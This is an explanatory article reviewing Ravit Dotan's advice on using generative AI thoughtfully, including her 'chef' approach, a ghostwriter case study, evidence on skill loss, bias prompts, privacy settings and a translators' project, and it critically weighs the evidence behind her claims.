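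The two positions can be combined. An agency could accept a short form at the first meeting and still refuse to sign a contract until it has seen test results, keeping trade secrets confidential where the law allows. It could also limit this scrutiny to products that might do serious harm. Kim and Kesari describe a similar process in San José. The city approves low-risk requests quickly, but for high-risk ones it requires a FactSheet, which its privacy and security teams review before testing the system.

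Some governments want more than the vendor's own claims. Newsom (2026), the governor of California, gave two state departments 120 days to recommend new certifications for state contracting. Federal policy is looser, and Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, criticises the latest federal purchasing memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that governments could also tell each other how a product turned out, which would give buyers evidence that doesn't come from the vendor. That will take organising, as the GAO, the US Congress's watchdog, found that the federal agencies it reviewed were not yet systematically collecting lessons from their own AI purchases.

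## How does she advise people to use generative AI?

On The Road to Accountable AI, Dotan said she had recently moved from working only on governance frameworks to teaching people to use AI thoughtfully. She argued that frameworks set out the systems a company should have, but not how to get them working in a real organisation. She also thinks that people who order finished work from a chatbot lose skills and stop reviewing the results critically. A policy or disclosure form can't make up for that, so she wants to teach responsible habits as part of the work itself.

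Another reason, she told Pondering AI, is that people who are not engineers now build AI tools. Anyone who can write clear instructions can make a custom GPT in ChatGPT, a project in Claude or a Gem in Gemini. Each gives a chatbot standing instructions for a particular job. She complained that her field still thinks mainly about companies that develop models and neglects how to build a custom chatbot responsibly.

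### Takeout and chef

Dotan thinks most people use AI in what she calls the takeout approach, where they hand a whole task to a chatbot ("write my email") and accept roughly what comes back. She objects that the results are often poor, because they contain errors or don't match what the person had in mind. People can also produce more and more without getting anywhere, which she compares to roller skating on a treadmill. She adds that people who spend their time hunting for the perfect prompt begin to wonder whether anyone needs them.

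Her alternative, the chef approach, keeps the person in charge throughout, much as a chef plans a dish and tastes it while cooking. In practice the method has five steps:

1. Divide the task into smaller ones.
2. Decide where AI could help with each, preferably by helping the person think rather than by producing the final result.
3. Build a tool for that part, such as a custom chatbot with its own instructions.
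4. Use the tool to produce several options, then compare and revise them.
5. Keep the decisions, including the decision that the work is finished.

Dotan contrasts this approach with the common advice to keep "humans in the loop", which usually means that a person approves what a system has produced. In her approach, the user runs the process and brings AI in at chosen points. She also thinks that people who use AI only to automate routine chores miss its value for the core of their work. This suggestion is bolder than it sounds, because losing a skill would do the most harm in the core of a job.

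### A ghostwriter's process

Dotan's main example is her client Emily Crookston, who ghostwrites business books. Together they divided Crookston's work into four parts:

| Part | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Ideation | Developing the concept of the book with the client |
| Outline | Creating the book's structure |
| Content | Writing the chapters and sections |
| Tone | Capturing the client's own voice |

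For each part, they worked out how AI could help Crookston think about what she was trying to achieve. Dotan describes the outline stage in most detail. A takeout user would ask for an outline of a business book about leadership and edit the result. Crookston instead uses a custom chatbot that guides her in generating several outlines at once and revising them. Comparing the outlines helps her see where a concept could lead. This is slower than asking for a single outline, but Dotan says it still makes Crookston far more productive than she was before.

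Dotan says that Crookston went from handling six book clients a year to being able to manage "up to 100", and reached $100,000 in revenue within eight months while maintaining quality. This is one case, and Dotan helped build the process as a consultant and teaches the method.

The "up to 100" figure is a capacity, not a count of books, and a hundred books a year would mean finishing about two a week. Revenue of $100,000 in eight months is equivalent to $150,000 a year, or $1,500 per client for 100 clients, which is very little for ghostwriting a book. Crookston probably served far fewer clients, or sold many of them something smaller than a full book. Dotan does not give the actual number of clients or the earlier revenue, or explain how anyone judged quality. The case shows that a professional found the process worth using, but not how much of her income came from it.

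### Brainstorming

Dotan thinks that people who ask a chatbot for ideas hand over their thinking, even when they supply plenty of context. In *How to use AI for brainstorming without cognitive decline*, she illustrates two alternatives with another of Crookston's projects, the Wedding Oracle, a chatbot for couples who want a small wedding without the conventional "shoulds". Crookston originally imagined a tool that would plan a whole wedding in an hour, but they began with three decisions: the venue, the vibe and the guests' experience.

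Crookston wanted the chatbot to make suggestions. The first version asked an opening question, then a series of targeted ones to bring out what the user already had in mind, and made suggestions only after that. Dotan reports that this worked in that the ideas came from the user, but Crookston found the process boring and the questions too leading.

The next version borrows from tarot. After a few introductory questions, the user picks one of three face-down cards, sees the picture and reflects on how it relates to the decision. Dotan likens this to a Rorschach test, in which people say what they see in an inkblot. Crookston made the cards with AI and ran a focus group on the chatbot, which was still in beta when Dotan wrote about it.

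Crookston's complaint about leading questions applies beyond weddings, since a question can steer someone as much as a suggestion can, and less visibly. Writing down some ideas before opening the chatbot would help. In Northwestern Engineering's *Getting AI to Think With You, Not for You*, Liz Gerber recommends starting with pen and paper so that AI does not anchor people's thinking. She also suggests brainstorming with another person before bringing in AI as a third partner. Gerber's order is stricter than that of the Wedding Oracle, whose users begin with the chatbot.

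Research on teams supports the view that how people use AI matters. On a 2024 Stanford GSB podcast, Jeremy Utley said that teams in his study had to follow certain practices to do better with AI, and that most did not. He warned against treating AI as an oracle or a search engine that supplies the answer, which resembles Dotan's idea of takeout. The study used an earlier generation of chatbots, so the size of any advantage may have changed.

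### Do people lose skills?

Dotan writes that it is "becoming clear" that using chatbots can lead to cognitive decline. She cites an MIT study and quotes a reader who commented on one of her LinkedIn posts that AI was making them both faster and dumber. Brain Farts' *The Memory Thieves*, a podcast episode about the study, reports that it had 54 participants and lasted four months. The episode also reports that students who wrote essays with ChatGPT showed 55% weaker brain connectivity, and that more than 80% of ChatGPT users could not quote from their own essays.

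This is weaker evidence than Dotan suggests. She describes the result as reduced brain activity, but connectivity is how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked. Weaker connectivity while someone uses a chatbot also does not show lasting decline, just as it would not for someone using a calculator. To show decline, researchers would have to find that people did worse afterwards without the chatbot. Media coverage of such findings tends to lose important nuance, according to Peter Attia MD, a physician's health site. The memory result is easier to interpret and does support her worry that people barely engage with text they have not written.

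A mathematics study led by the Wharton School comes closer to testing for lost skill. According to an article on the site of Definable, an AI vendor, students performed better with a chatbot but did worse than a control group once they lost access to it. This is good evidence that a chatbot can get in the way of learning, but it is less informative about someone like Crookston, who already knew how to structure a book. The same article cites Michael Gerlich of SBS Swiss Business School, who found weaker critical thinking among students who used chatbots more. That could also be because weaker thinkers rely more on chatbots.

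Experienced workers may also be at risk, however. New Scientist reports research in which even trained professionals stopped thinking critically when using generative AI. In a talk on AI as a tool for thought, Sarkar (2025) concluded that people working with AI have fewer ideas, think about them less critically and remember them less well.

Dotan treats summarising a text in a familiar field as a low-risk use of AI, but Sarkar argues that small, mundane tasks keep people in practice for hard ones. If so, a person could follow Dotan's chef approach, hand over only the parts that look trivial, and still lose that practice.

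The evidence therefore supports her warning about handing over whole tasks better than it supports her remedy. New Scientist found that many researchers suspect people could use AI to think better, but this doesn't prove that they can. In *A chatbot that asks questions could help you spot when it makes no sense*, Heikkilä described a promising early study suggesting that people might think more critically about a chatbot's statements if its design made them engage more actively, which fits Dotan's guided questions. A proper test of the chef approach would resemble the mathematics study. People would use the method for some months and then do the same work without AI, and their results would be compared with those of a group who had used chatbots in the ordinary way.

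### Prompts that express doubt

Some of Dotan's advice is for people who don't want to build anything. In April 2025 she published a newsletter issue on making a chatbot sound uncertain in order to become a better thinker, along with her own critical-thinking prompt. An opinion piece in Education Week (2025) makes a similar diagnosis, arguing that AI companies discourage chatbots from expressing uncertainty, so the chatbots give authoritative answers even to questions that may have none. It says the companies are unlikely to fix this soon. It also describes its writers' own experiments with teaching students to ask chatbots for sources, and says that a few hours of instruction can make students pay more attention to where information comes from.

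Asking a chatbot to be less confident may not show the user which answers are doubtful. A chatbot that gets eight out of ten questions right may put "possibly" in front of all ten answers, and the user still won't know which two to check. The change of tone can still remind the user to check at all, which seems to be the benefit Dotan has in mind. Asking for sources gives the user something to check against, as long as they open the sources and confirm that they exist.

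### Bias and personal data

In December 2024 Dotan published a guide to anti-bias prompts and bias testing, with results from an experiment on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The companies have since replaced those models, so anyone relying on such a prompt should retest it on the current ones. One simple test is to send the same request several times, changing only a name or pronoun, and compare the answers. Dotan's *Fairness* page also lists a summary of research on bias in AI résumé screening and a case study of a startup that reduced bias with few resources, both from July 2025.

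Independent research suggests that help with prompts makes people more alert to bias. Penn State's *Prompt coaching tool raises user awareness of bias in generative AI systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 344 people recruited online each used an image generator to create a character. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive coaching on writing inclusive prompts, coaching on writing detailed prompts, or no coaching. When someone asked for beautiful girls in a forest, for example, the inclusive coaching warned that the prompt defined female beauty by appearance and suggested "enchanting individuals" instead.

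People who received the inclusive coaching reported more awareness of bias than those with no coaching, and more confidence in their prompts than either of the other groups. But both kinds of coaching frustrated users. Some resented what felt like "a slap on the wrist", and the tool warned about a request for a cute toad.

These results are participants' self-reports, not measurements of bias in their images. Some participants complained that the system warned them about bias and then produced biased images anyway. The experiment supports Dotan's aim of making users more thoughtful, but it does not show that a better prompt fixes biased output.

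The support is more direct on political slant. In *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, Harrison (2025) reports a study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in chatbots' answers. Many of the models gave more neutral answers when prompted to, and more users trusted those answers. So a prompt can change how an answer on a contested topic comes across. But the same may not work for a chatbot ranking job applicants, where the bias may lie in the choice of candidates rather than the wording.

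Dotan's data-protection guides for ChatGPT and Google date from August 2024 and July 2025. Privacy settings change, so readers may want to compare her steps with another list. Privacy International's *ChatGPT* guide explains how to stop OpenAI from training its model on a user's chats, delete old chats, check which outside apps have access and turn off personalised advertising. It also recommends two-factor authentication, which requires a code as well as a password.

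This advice matters more with the chef approach, because a person who builds AI into the core of their work may give it more sensitive material. A ghostwriter's notes, for instance, could contain a client's unpublished ideas and business secrets.

### Cheating, waste and the purpose of a task

Dotan's advice on whether to use AI at all starts from norms people already have, such as not cheating in exams. She told Pondering AI that handing in a generated paper is cheating too, although it somehow feels different.

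She then qualified the argument by adding that AI also changes which tasks are worth doing, so it may matter less that a person writes every word of a paper. If so, the old norm doesn't settle every case, because people first have to agree on what the paper is for. An essay meant to teach a student to write, for example, has a different purpose from a report meant to inform a manager. Her own example raises a similar question, since ghostwriting clients may expect to know how much AI goes into their books, and Dotan doesn't say what Crookston tells them.

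Dotan wants people to avoid wasting AI, as she learned to avoid wasting water. She grew up with Israeli advertisements in which a woman's face dried and cracked like parched ground, and she learned not to leave a hose running. People don't see the resources AI uses, she said, much as packaging hides where meat comes from.

In support, she claimed that using generative AI consumes more resources than training it. She gave no figures, and whether this is true depends on how much people use a model. A company trains a given model once, but every request uses more resources. If training took as much energy as answering ten billion requests, and people sent a billion a day, use would overtake training after ten days. A model that few people used might never reach that point. Her claim is therefore plausible for popular chatbots but not true of generative AI in general. It also concerns total use,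 and one person's short question is a tiny part of that. For her advice to work, users would need to know which requests take the most computing, since making a video takes far more than answering a brief question.

Dotan's view that the harm depends largely on the use case is a useful corrective to generic lists of risks, but some harms occur whatever the purpose. Kimberly Nevala, the podcast's host, pointed out that large models use a lot of energy regardless of what people do with them. Companies also decide which uses to build and promote. Dotan accepts this, and she criticised developers of general-purpose models for pretending that only users are responsible.

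### Rebuilding translators' work

Dotan is now trying to apply her ideas to a whole profession, translation, through a project with FIT Europe that she co-leads. She says translators face severe economic pressure, stress and a loss of control over their work. She announced the project on 7 May 2026 and invited readers to take part.

This will be a harder test than Crookston's case, because the chef approach assumes that people can design their own work process, and many translators have lost that control. An agency that sends a translator a machine-made draft to correct has already decided where AI comes in. Higher productivity may not solve the economic problem either. One ghostwriter who can take on many more clients may prosper, but if every translator could do the same, there might not be enough work for them all and prices could fall. To find a way forward, the profession would probably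 need the agreement of agencies and clients as well as new skills.

The project has not yet published results. About two weeks after the announcement, Dotan put out a second call, this time for allies to help build the way forward.
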